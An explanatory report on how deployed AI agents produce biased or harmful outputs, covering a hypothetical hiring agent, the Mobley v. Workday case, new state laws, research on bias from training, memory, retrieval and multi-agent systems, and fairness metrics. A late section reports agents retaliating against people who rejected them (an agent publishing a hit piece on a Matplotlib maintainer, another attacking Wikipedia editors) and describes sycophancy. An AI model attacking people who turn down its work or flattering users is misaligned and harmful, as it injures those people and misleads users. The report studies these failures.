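# Biased and harmful outputs from deployed AI agents: how they arise, how they are tested for, and how they are reported and corrected

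## What counts as a biased or harmful output, and who answers for it

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more) to take actions or make decisions, often with outside tools, a memory of earlier work and retrieved documents. Companies use agents to screen job applicants, recommend credit, sort patients and answer customers. An agent's output can treat one group of people worse than another for no good reason, or it can harm people regardless of their group. Much of the public argument about such outputs began with hiring software, some of it older than agents. Daniel Wiessner of Reuters cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). That figure includes simple matching and ranking programs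 as well as agents.

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a hiring agent to help fill forty store-manager jobs from 4,000 applications. The agent reads each application, looks up the job description and the chain's notes on earlier hires, and checks dates of employment against a public professional profile. It then gives the candidate a score out of 100, with a two-sentence reason. Candidates who score 72 or more get an email offering interview times, and the rest get a rejection. A recruiter can overrule any of this, but with 4,000 applications she mostly looks at the highest-scoring candidates. The score, the written reason, the email and the choice of what to look up are all outputs. The company that built or supplied the agent is its developer, and the chain, which uses it on real applicants, is its deployer.

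### Biased outputs and harmful outputs

A biased output is an answer or action that differs by group membership when the task does not justify the difference. The groups that matter most in law are those defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A harmful output is one that injures someone. Many outputs are both biased and harmful, but an output can be either without being the other.

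Two applications to the supermarket chain could be identical except for the applicants' names, Mohammed and Matthew. If the agent gives Mohammed 71 and Matthew 74, and the cut-off is 72, only Mohammed is refused. The written reasons are courteous and almost the same, so a reviewer checking for offensive language would pass both. If the gap persists when someone resubmits the same files many times, the score is biased, and it is also harmful because Mohammed loses an interview. He has no way of noticing this, and the recruiter could notice only by comparing the two files, which she has no reason to do.

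An output can be harmful without being biased. Suppose applicants ask about the pre-employment drug test, and the agent tells all of them to stop taking prescription medicines two days beforehand. This advice is dangerous, but everyone who asks gets the same reply, whatever their race or sex, so a test that compared the agent's replies across groups would not detect the problem.

In the opposite case, an agent should treat groups differently. For example, a clinic's agent may ask women, but not men, about pregnancy before it recommends an acne drug known to cause birth defects. This difference has a sound medical reason, and removing it would make the agent's answers worse.

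The definition depends mostly on the words "where the task does not justify the difference", and people disagree about how to apply them. For example, the supermarket chain might reasonably want managers with recent experience, and so count a gap in someone's employment history against them, but gaps also follow cancer treatment and long illness. Claims Journal reported that in June 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss a claim that software from Workday, a Californian supplier of human-resources systems, weeds out applicants through such "proxy indicators" of disability. Lin did not decide that the software does this, or that considering a gap is improper. Even so, a developer can't settle the matter by deleting the "disability" field from the application form, because an employment gap can still indicate a disability.

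Researchers also sort these harms by what people lose. Allocative harm affects who gets a job, a loan, an appointment or some other good, while representational harm lies in how an output portrays a group. If the hiring agent's written reasons tend to describe women as "supportive" and men with the same record as "decisive", that is representational harm, even if the scores are equal. It may also lead to allocative harm, because a recruiter who wants decisive store managers will use those reasons to choose candidates, and some women will lose interviews. Interviews are much easier to count than portrayals, which is probably one reason the lawsuits have mostly been about allocation.

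### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately excludes one group, regardless of intent.

Disparate impact and disparate treatment require different proof. Lin set out both tests in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), an earlier ruling in the Workday case. A plaintiff who alleges disparate impact must show a significant disparity affecting a protected group, identify the specific practice at issue, and show that the practice caused the disparity. As a rule of thumb for the first step, US agencies compare groups' success rates using the four-fifths rule. A plaintiff who alleges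 disparate treatment must belong to a protected class, have been qualified for the job, and have suffered an adverse decision. That plaintiff must also show intent to discriminate, and either that similar people outside the class fared better or that other circumstances point to discrimination. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because the complaint contained no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Under the appeals court decisions she followed, knowing that a policy hurts a group is not enough to show intent.

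This scheme is hard to apply to software. Mohammed's score of 71 looks like disparate treatment in the everyday sense, because only the name changed. But a court will ask what the people at the company intended, and a developer who never compared scores by group may not have intended to discriminate. Most complaints about automated decisions are therefore more likely to succeed as disparate impact claims.

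It also covers rules that apply to everyone equally. The supermarket's agent might deduct five points for any career break longer than six months. More women than men take long breaks to look after children, so women's scores would fall further as a group. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination by race or sex, an employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This is fairly close to showing that the task justifies the difference, and the burden of proof is on the employer.

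An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The order did not repeal the statutes, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

### Developer and deployer

If the chain's agent marks Mohammed down, either the developer or the chain could be at fault. The developer chose the language model, wrote the agent's standing instructions and designed the scoring. The chain supplied the job description, connected its notes on past hires, set the cut-off at 72 and decided that nobody would read the refusals before they went out. Neither can easily investigate alone, because the developer may never see who applied and the chain usually can't inspect or retrain the model. A third company is often involved too, because firms that sell hiring agents commonly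 build them on someone else's language model. "Developer" here covers both suppliers, although a court might well treat them differently.

Colorado has tried to put some of this division into law. Its governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions on employment, education, housing, lending, insurance and health care, among others (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The act replaces an earlier Colorado law that imposed duties of care and risk assessment on companies. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new act instead requires notice when automated processing materially influences such a decision, and gives consumers limited rights when the decision goes against them. Individuals still cannot sue under the act themselves (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

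In Colorado, both developers and deployers may face liability in discrimination cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado Governor signed Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. The act also voids contract clauses that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of the technology. Without that provision, the company with more bargaining power could have made the other cover that liability. Holland & Knight (2026) think the change calls for immediate review of AI vendor contracts.

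Connecticut has addressed the employer's responsibility more directly. Since 1 October 2026, Mills reports, an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool. The supermarket would answer for rejecting Mohammed even if it did not know how the agent arrived at 71. The rule leaves open whether Mohammed could also sue the developer, which was not his prospective employer.

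### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on that question began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday. According to his complaint, as summarised by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in 2024, he had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One job had requirements that mirrored the contract work he was already doing at Hewlett Packard. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., so he infers that no human read it. No court has found these allegations to be true, and Workday says they are false. It told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that its tools look only at job qualifications.

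Some of the software in dispute differs from the kind described above. Mobley's applications go back to 2017, before companies were selling language-model agents, and the three features now at issue are matching and ranking tools. One compares a CV with a job posting, one measures how well an application fits an opening, and one points recruiters to past applicants. The case matters for agents because its reasoning about vendors does not depend on the technology inside the product.

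Federal law forbids discrimination by an "employer", and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer in any ordinary sense. His lawyers argued, among other things, that Workday was an employment agency. Lin rejected that in 2024, because an agency finds workers for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. His lawyers also argued that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, a person or company to which someone else hands over a function. The relevant statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin held that Workday could fall within that definition, even though software did the rejecting, because its customers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional employer's job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward.

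Workday's lawyers replied that the statutes make employers liable for what their agents do, but do not make the agents themselves liable. Lin asked them about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who buy it do not know this. Workday's counsel accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know. Nobody would then be liable unless the vendor was. This argument is persuasive for intentional discrimination, though Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in the same order. The gap in liability is smaller for disparate impact claims, since an employer can be liable without knowing what the tool does. For those claims, the ruling rests more on the wording of the statutes and on the risk that applicants would have little recourse.

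Lin also limited who counts as an employer's agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards those over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Nor is the email provider that carries the rejections. The supermarket's hiring agent scores people and sends the refusals, so its supplier would be treated like Workday. A company that only provided the underlying language model is harder to classify, and Lin's case did not involve one. The supermarket delegated nothing to that company directly, but the model plays a much larger part in the decision than a spreadsheet does.

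On 22 June 2026, Lin expanded Workday's potential liability under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday wanted its liability to depend on its customers' liability. Lin held that a vendor is directly liable for its own regulated activity on an employer's behalf. A state-law claim of aiding and abetting had failed in 2024, partly because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated against him, and direct liability removes that obstacle. The act also protects applicants who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Lin threw out two additions to the complaint, a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory about Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs had not obtained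 permission to add them.

The age claims could still fail, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Lin disagrees. In July 2026, Workday failed to get permission to appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which people over forty join by opting in. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) said Mobley had met a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have since joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the collective, and in a second filing it opposed wider classes for race, sex, age and disability.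 According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the court papers and on Reuters, Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored or screened them. Workday also says that customers switch on and configure the features themselves, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data handed over in the case contain no ages.

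The last of these is a serious weakness in a case about age, if the description is fair. Another of Workday's points is less convincing. Workday says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications for most jobs end that way, so these reports don't show whether older applicants did relatively worse where the features were on, which is the comparison that matters.

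Workday may hold better evidence, since it says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the bias-testing data, but a magistrate judge denied the request in May 2026, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood). Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results.

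Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims individually. An applicant in Mohammed's position, who has only one refusal to point to and cannot see anyone else's score, would struggle to show a disparity.

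## How a deployed agent comes to produce biased or harmful outputs

Even if Mohammed could see every applicant's score, he wouldn't know why the supermarket chain's agent gave him 71 and Matthew 74 for the same file. The three-point difference could come from the language model's training, the chain's instructions, a document the agent looked up, or something it stored about the recruiter months earlier. The developer would have to fix some of these faults, and the chain would have to fix others. Researchers have mostly studied them one at a time, with simulated applicants, so their results show more about what can go wrong than about how often it does at a real employer.

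### Associations and preferences from training

Developers make a language model in two main steps. They first train it on an enormous body of text by repeatedly correcting its guesses about the next word. The resulting model, called a base model, picks up the patterns in that text. If most of the managers in the text are men, the model will link managers with men, although nobody intended this. In the second step, post-training, developers adjust the base model using examples of good answers and ratings of its replies. This teaches it to follow instructions and avoid offensive language, but it can also add preferences the base model did not have.

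In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models before and after post-training to separate its effects from those of earlier training. Each test gave the model a vacancy and two worker profiles and asked which person to call for an interview. The researchers varied one profile's name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and its graduation date, to suggest someone under 35 or over 45. They covered 76 occupations and ran every version twenty times, placing the altered profile first in half of the runs because the order of the candidates can affect the choice.

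The clearest result was that post-training lowered older applicants' chances in eight of the ten models, with an average shift of 3.6 percentage points across all ten. The developer of one model, Olmo, publishes its intermediate versions, so the researchers could see that the age gap grew when the developer trained the model on worked examples. That stage also improved the model's matching of people to jobs more than any other, so a developer could not simply leave it out. Nobody has yet identified what in the examples counts against older people.

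Shifts for race and sex were less consistent. Post-training almost removed a gap of about seven points against Black applicants in Gemma 3 and Granite 4, but it also gave Granite 4 a ten-point age gap where there had been none. In Nemotron Nano 3, a preference for women grew from 3.3 points to 9.8.

Post-training also made the models agree with one another more. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models gave that person less than a 50% chance of being chosen over the other candidate. The share of such applicants rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models came to agree about qualifications, but the share was higher among older applicants (20.1%) than younger ones (14.5%). If one chain's agent rejects an applicant because of age, a rival chain's agent may therefore reject them too, even if it uses a different model. All ten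 models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the profiles were structured lists, so the figures may not apply to large commercial models reading full CVs.

Changing an application's language probably wouldn't remove such leanings. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a lean towards benevolent answers and attributes it to post-training. Researchers translated four benchmarks into Chinese and reran them on three models. The size of the lean changed, but its direction never did.

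### Even-handed answers and unequal decisions

A model can answer questions about groups without showing bias and still treat their members differently. The usual explanation is that post-training mostly corrects what a model writes when prejudice is plainly the subject. If asked whether women make good managers, the model gives the answer its developers rewarded. But when it scores a job application that contains only a name, some dates and a list of jobs, the associations from the first step of training can still affect the score. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes this argument and compares such models to people who hold egalitarian views but act on stereotypes.

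Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that models from 2023 and 2024 could do well on a standard bias test and still make biased decisions. They gave GPT-4 questions from the test, BBQ, about short stories that leave open who did something wrong. GPT-4 correctly replied that it had too little information 98% of the time. The researchers then had it write profiles of a white and a Black candidate and recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post.

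Newer models show a similar pattern. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaces explicit group labels with characteristics that only hint at the group. When the story didn't contain enough information to answer the question, all eight open-weight models were more biased with hints than with labels. When it did, bias was close to zero. Hiring is mostly like the first case, because two similar CVs don't show who would run a store better.

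The gap between a model's answers and its actions can be very wide. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) tested GPT-4o on twelve combinations of scenario and social group. The model showed significant bias in one when asked directly. When agents built on it played people from those groups and had to act, their choices differed significantly in eleven. Some of that difference may reflect how the model expects such people to behave, and an agent that judges applicants has a different task. Even so, a questionnaire about attitudes would have missed nearly all of the difference, whereas a benchmark of decisions, such as AgentFairBench, at least tests what agents choose.

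An agent's written reasons don't help much in detecting bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the cue to race or sex changed. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or sex. The researchers then identified patterns of internal activity that track race and sex in four open models, and shifted those patterns to a neutral midpoint while the models were running. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below one. The patterns came from a separate set of invented scenarios, but the correction also worked on CVs where the only clue to race was an alumni group at a historically Black college.

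This is better evidence than any questionnaire because it shows that the decisions depended on something inside the model that corresponds to race. The supermarket could not make this repair without access to the model's internals.

### The deployer's instructions

The chain's own contribution to the bias starts with the text it gives the agent about the company and the job. Karvonen and Marks first had models screen real IT CVs under instructions not to discriminate, and found almost no racial gap. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. Despite the same instructions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash now showed racial gaps of six to nine percentage points in interview rates. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the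 gaps back.

Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and the largest reached 12 points. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed the diversity language taken from Meta's careers page, so that language does not seem to explain them. Nobody knows why company details have this effect. GPT-4's job recommendations showed the opposite bias, perhaps because the models in this study are newer, or because dividing two jobs between two people is a different task from accepting or rejecting a single candidate.

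Nobody can therefore predict from the models' general reputation whether Mohammed's name will raise or lower his score. The result also weakens any assurance from the developer, because a fairness test run with the developer's standard instructions is little evidence of how the agent will behave after the chain has added its culture statement and told it to be selective. The study did not include the detailed job descriptions that most real employers would supply, and these could change the gaps again.

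### Retrieved documents

The supermarket's agent looks up the job description and the notes on earlier hires before it scores anyone. A search tool usually picks documents by their similarity to the query, and it can only find what somebody wrote down. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the resulting distortion retrieval bias. In its example, someone asks about a welfare scheme in Santali, an Indian language, and the system answers from an English circular or not at all. The order of the retrieved text also affects the output, because models use the beginning and end more than the middle.

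At the supermarket, the notes might describe thirty successful managers who all came from rival chains. Mohammed ran his family's grocery for nine years, so nothing in the notes resembles his career, and the agent has less evidence to cite in his favour. Auditing what the notes cover would help him more than giving the model another fairness instruction. The Santali example illustrates a mechanism but does not measure how much it harms people in practice.

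Measurements from one recruiting agent are hard to interpret. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, simulated 1,000 recruiters and had an agent search a pool of professional biographies for each vacancy. They measured attention by weighting candidates by rank, since recruiters look hardest at the top of a list. With a plain search that ignored the recruiter's history, men received 83% of the attention when the recruiter had previously picked men and 61% when the recruiter had picked women. But the researchers had made the recruiters' past choices follow each profession's ratio of men to women, and the candidates came from the same professions, so much of the imbalance may reflect who was in the pool.

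### Memory

In the next steps of the same experiment, Gharat and colleagues forced the search to return ten men and ten women, then had GPT-4.1 reorder the list using a summary of the recruiter's past choices. Men's share of attention rose from 53% to 58% if the recruiter had picked men before, and fell from 52% to 40% if the recruiter had picked women. When the agent could use gender at every stage, men's share was 69% for recruiters who had picked men and 21% for those who had picked women.

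Before searching, the agent wrote instructions for itself, and 60.5% of them mentioned a preference for one gender. Removing explicit signs of gender from the biographies nearly stopped the reordering effect, although words such as "actress" and "priest" remained as clues. The researchers built the pattern into the recruiters' histories, so the experiment shows that an agent can copy and strengthen a tendency, but not how strong that tendency is among real recruiters. The personalised lists also resembled the recruiters' earlier choices more closely than the plain lists did, which a recruiter would probably take as a sign that the agent was improving.

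An agent can also pick up prejudice from casual remarks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated 100 exchanges between a user and an agent with long-term memory. The user asked ordinary exam questions, but another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudice as background, for instance by blaming a setback on a group's supposed failings. Every twenty exchanges, the researchers had the agent give scores from 0 to 100 to people who differed only in group membership. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, which is zero when all the averages are the same.

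DeepSeek-V3.1 with the memory system Mem0 did worst. When prejudiced remarks were most frequent, its bias rose by 5.65 points over eighty exchanges, compared with 1.72 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 with another memory system, Letta. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. Remarks about one kind of group increased bias about another kind in 70% of the combinations, though about half would be increases if the changes were random. Remarks about age often reduced the other biases, perhaps because they led the model to concentrate on efficiency.

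A standing instruction to stay neutral and ignore biased history did little. With one memory system, it reduced the rise by 4% for DeepSeek and 15% for Claude Haiku 3. Adding a second agent worked better. This agent had no memory of the user and labelled prejudiced memories so that the first agent could discount them. It reduced the rise by 43% to 55% when the second agent ran on DeepSeek, but helped little or not at all when it ran on a very small model.

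These studies concern what an agent remembers about its user, who in hiring is the recruiter. An agent may also remember the people it judges. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that if an agent once guessed that a customer was "likely low income", the guess can carry over into every later conversation with that customer. The customer can't ask the company to correct the guess, because it isn't in any official record. *Memories that Discriminate* adds that safety filters may miss biased interpretations of memory when the stored text contains no openly stereotyped phrase.

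### The choice of tool and the final score

The supermarket's agent also decides what to check. It might look for Mohammed's public professional profile, find nobody with the right dates, and treat the missing profile as a discrepancy, or it might find a different Mohammed. If the agent checks some groups more often, or if some groups have fewer public records, those groups will lose more points under the same checking rule.

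The evidence on this stage is thin. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that agents with personal memories make more mistakes in their tool calls, even when the memories are true, because they carry details into tasks where those details don't belong. Its tests did not compare demographic groups. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) does, but its agents play members of those groups. Its 506 cases come from GPT-5.4, and most broadly recurred in two other models. Agents playing Native Americans and Pacific Islanders were more likely to reserve a childcare place by texting the provider than by using the centre's online portal. An assistant that did this for a real parent would choose a different tool because of the parent's ethnicity. Neither paper measures whether a hiring agent investigates some applicants more than others.

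The last step turns everything the agent has gathered into a score, and a cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. Suppose the scores of applicants like Matthew are normally distributed, with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 8. About 19% of them reach the cut-off of 72. If equally good applicants like Mohammed score three points lower across the board, only about 11% do. A reviewer who compared only the averages might well think a three-point difference too small to matter.

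An agent's bias can also depend on the form of the question. Asking for reasons before a yes-or-no answer removed the racial gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's set-ups but not in another. A chain that switches from yes-or-no decisions to scores out of 100 is in effect using an untested agent.

### Feedback from past decisions

Some months later the chain will know how its new managers have performed, and it may pass the results back to the agent, but it will never know how the people it rejected would have done. If the first two managers from one group happen to do badly, the agent may stop choosing people from that group and so never get the evidence that would correct this mistake.

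Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested models with a hiring game from psychology. In each of forty rounds, a model filled a vacancy with one of four applicants, each from a different invented group, and then learned whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job. The researchers measured how far the groups were separated into different types of job, from 0 (each group spread evenly over the four types) to 2 (complete separation). Because the game is short, fair random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0. Human players scored 0.84, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, with OpenAI's o3 at 1.83.

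Existing stereotypes can't explain much of this, because the groups were fictional and, in most models, which group ended up in which job changed from game to game. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did. Repeating a choice that had worked was in one sense sensible, since nine in ten hires succeeded and the instructions rewarded only successful hires.

When the researchers cut the success rate to 10%, most models spread the groups more evenly, though not reliably. Making the models' output more random had little effect. The most dependable remedy was to make diversity part of the stated goal, so that trying other groups served the goal. An American employer might need legal advice before using that instruction, because in real hiring the groups could be races or sexes. This evidence comes from a game, and a deployed agent's feedback would arrive more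 slowly and be less informative, since a store can do badly for reasons unrelated to its manager.

### When several agents decide together

The chain could divide the work among several agents, with one summarising the application, another scoring it and a third checking the result. This could correct individual errors or compound them. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of three models with the same models working alone. The study used ten models in twenty groups. Eight groups judged credit risk from German bank records, and the other twelve predicted from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

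The three models in each group discussed each case until they agreed or reached five rounds. In one format, they read and revised one another's answers from the start. In the other, each model drafted an answer before seeing the rest. The table shows three of the groups that predicted income. Each figure is the difference in accuracy between predictions for men and for women, so 0.10 is a gap of ten percentage points.

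| Models in the group | Gap for each model alone | Gap after open discussion | Gap after independent drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its own. In the third, discussion reduced the gap to the fairest member's level in one format and close to that level in the other. Testing the models separately could not have predicted all three results. But the income test covered only 488 people, and the difference between 0.115 and 0.133 depends on a handful of them.

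The pattern across all the groups is more persuasive. Discussion usually narrowed the accuracy gap slightly. Compared with a member working alone, the median change was a fall of about 3% on income and 8% on credit. But in the worst 5% of credit comparisons the gap grew by at least 45%, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled. On some other measures, bias grew as much as tenfold, though even a small increase can produce a ratio that large when the single model's gap is close to zero. A bank that tested its models one by one would most likely be fine, but those tests would not warn it if it had combined models that become more biased when they work together.

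Agents arranged in a line may be riskier than agents in a discussion. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), a first judge assessed a case, which then went through agents with roles such as doctor and lawyer to a final summariser. The summariser's output was significantly more biased than the first judge's. One plausible reason is that agents in a line build on the opinion they receive, while agents in a discussion can also correct each other.

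In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026), Wu, Jiang and colleagues studied what happens when some of the agents in a system are biased from the start. The agents predicted whether students would pass or fail, using Portuguese school records of 395 mathematics students and 649 students of Portuguese. The researchers biased some agents with a covert instruction to favour one sex in borderline cases. They compared the results with those of the same system without the instruction, and added the fall in the predicted failure rate for the favoured sex to the rise for the other. A result of 0.10 means the two shifts total ten percentage points.

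The simplest system was a single predicting agent. The second added an agent that explained patterns in the data. The third also added a conventional statistical predictor and a judge agent, which decided cases where the statistical predictor and the language model disagreed. When the third system used Gemini 3, biasing only the predictor, the explainer or the judge with an instruction to favour female mathematics students produced shifts of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008 respectively. Biasing all three at once produced a shift of 0.366, nearly twice the sum of the separate shifts (0.188), probably because the two predictors disagreed more often and more cases went to the biased judge.

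The paper's figures don't support its claim that such amplification is a general pattern. In the same test, GPT-5.4's combined shift also exceeded the sum of the separate effects, but only slightly (0.103 against 0.070). The other three models shifted by less than the sum. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, shifted by 0.090, while its separate effects add up to 0.184. In the two-agent system, even Gemini 3's combined shift of 0.497 was well below the sum of 0.704.

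In the same figures, when only the predicting agent was biased, the system with the conventional predictor shifted 74% less on average than the two-agent system. Even with every agent biased, it shifted less than a lone biased agent did for four of the five models. So extra agents can reduce bias, particularly if one component reaches its answer in a different way and hasn't received the same bad instruction. But because the biased instruction was planted, these results show only how a bias spreads, not how often ordinary agents start with one.

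### Harmful outputs that are not biased

Many of the same stages can also produce outputs that harm people regardless of their group. A language model generates likely text, which may be false when it describes a person. If asked for a two-sentence reason for refusing Mohammed, the agent might write that he left his last job after a dispute, because such reasons often mention disputes. Giving the agent real documents makes invention less likely, but the agent may then attribute someone else's bankruptcy or conviction to him because they share a name.

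Unsafe advice can come from a tendency to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Ratings in post-training can encourage it, since people like replies that agree with them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. Memory makes the problem worse. *Beyond Similarity* reports tests in which agents were sycophantic in 19.3% of cases without memory and in roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. A clinic's agent that remembers a patient's dislike of a medicine might too readily agree that the patient can stop taking it.

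Abusive text usually comes from the training data, which contains plenty of abuse. Post-training suppresses it, but a deployer's instructions can bring it out again, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. An agent with tools can also send the text to an employer or publish it under a real person's name before anyone has read it.

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, using an account named crabby-rathbun, offered a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a popular program library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, turned it down. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 12 February. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent had searched through Shambaugh's past contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite,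 driven by ego and fear of competition.

The affair then led to a second harm, one that did not require a hostile agent. In its coverage, the news site Ars Technica published quotations that an AI had made up, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which summarises a later post by Shambaugh.

The rejected code, the reply and the post about Shambaugh were all public, so these events are well established, but it is less certain who decided to attack him. Shambaugh describes the agent as fully autonomous, and The Decoder relies on his account. Willison inferred from the account's profile and behaviour that it ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, according to a post by Shambaugh in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The database, a public catalogue of AI failures,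 still has "allegedly" in its title for the incident. Matt, in *Misaligned PRs*, mentions a worry that some apparent bots are people posing as bots. The agent's later apology doesn't settle the question, since either a person or a program could have written it.

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports a similar episode, in which an agent named Tom was banned from contributing to Wikipedia and then wrote several blog posts complaining about the editors who had banned it. This second case makes it less likely that the earlier episode was a freak accident.

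If MJ Rathbun acted alone, the cause could still lie at several of the stages that Mohammed's application passed through. The training text contains many quarrels between programmers, and a model could have learned from them that a rejected contributor writes an angry post. The operator might have instructed the agent to be combative, or told it to blog about its work without expecting this result. To distinguish between these causes, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and a complete record of what it read and did between the rejection and the post. Because the operator is anonymous, nobody else can be sure that such a record is complete.

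## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

A complete record of an agent's actions can show why it refused one applicant. To find out whether its refusals fall unfairly on one group, the supermarket chain has to compare many of them, and the result depends on which comparison it uses. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several comparisons, and an agent can pass one and fail another on the same applicants.

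For most of these comparisons, the chain has to sort each group's applicants both by whether the agent selected them, with a score of 72 or more, and by whether they were qualified, meaning they would have done the job well. This gives four counts. True positives (TP) are qualified people the agent selected, and false positives (FP) are unqualified people it selected. False negatives (FN) are qualified people it turned down, and true negatives (TN) are unqualified people it turned down. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that is qualified.

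### What each metric measures

| Metric | Formula | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | (TP + FP) / all applicants, equal across groups | Do the groups get interviews at the same rate? | Decisions and group membership |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate | How far is this group behind the most successful one? | Decisions and group membership |
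| Equal true-positive rates (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN), equal across groups | Do qualified people have the same chance in every group? | Also who was qualified, including among the rejected |
| Equal false-positive rates (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN), equal across groups | Do unqualified people get through equally often? | Also who was qualified, including among the rejected |
| Equal precision (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP), equal across groups | Is a selected person equally likely to be qualified? | Also who was qualified, among the selected |
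| Individual fairness | D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for any two people x and y | Do similar people get similar results? | A measure of how similar two applicants are |
| Counterfactual fairness | P(Y(g) = y) = P(Y(g′) = y) for the same person | Would this person have got the same result as a member of another group? | A model of what group membership causes |

Selection-rate parity does not depend on applicants' qualifications. The chain could satisfy it by choosing the best applicants from one group and choosing at random from the other. The second group's hires would then do worse in the job, and someone might later take that as evidence against the group.

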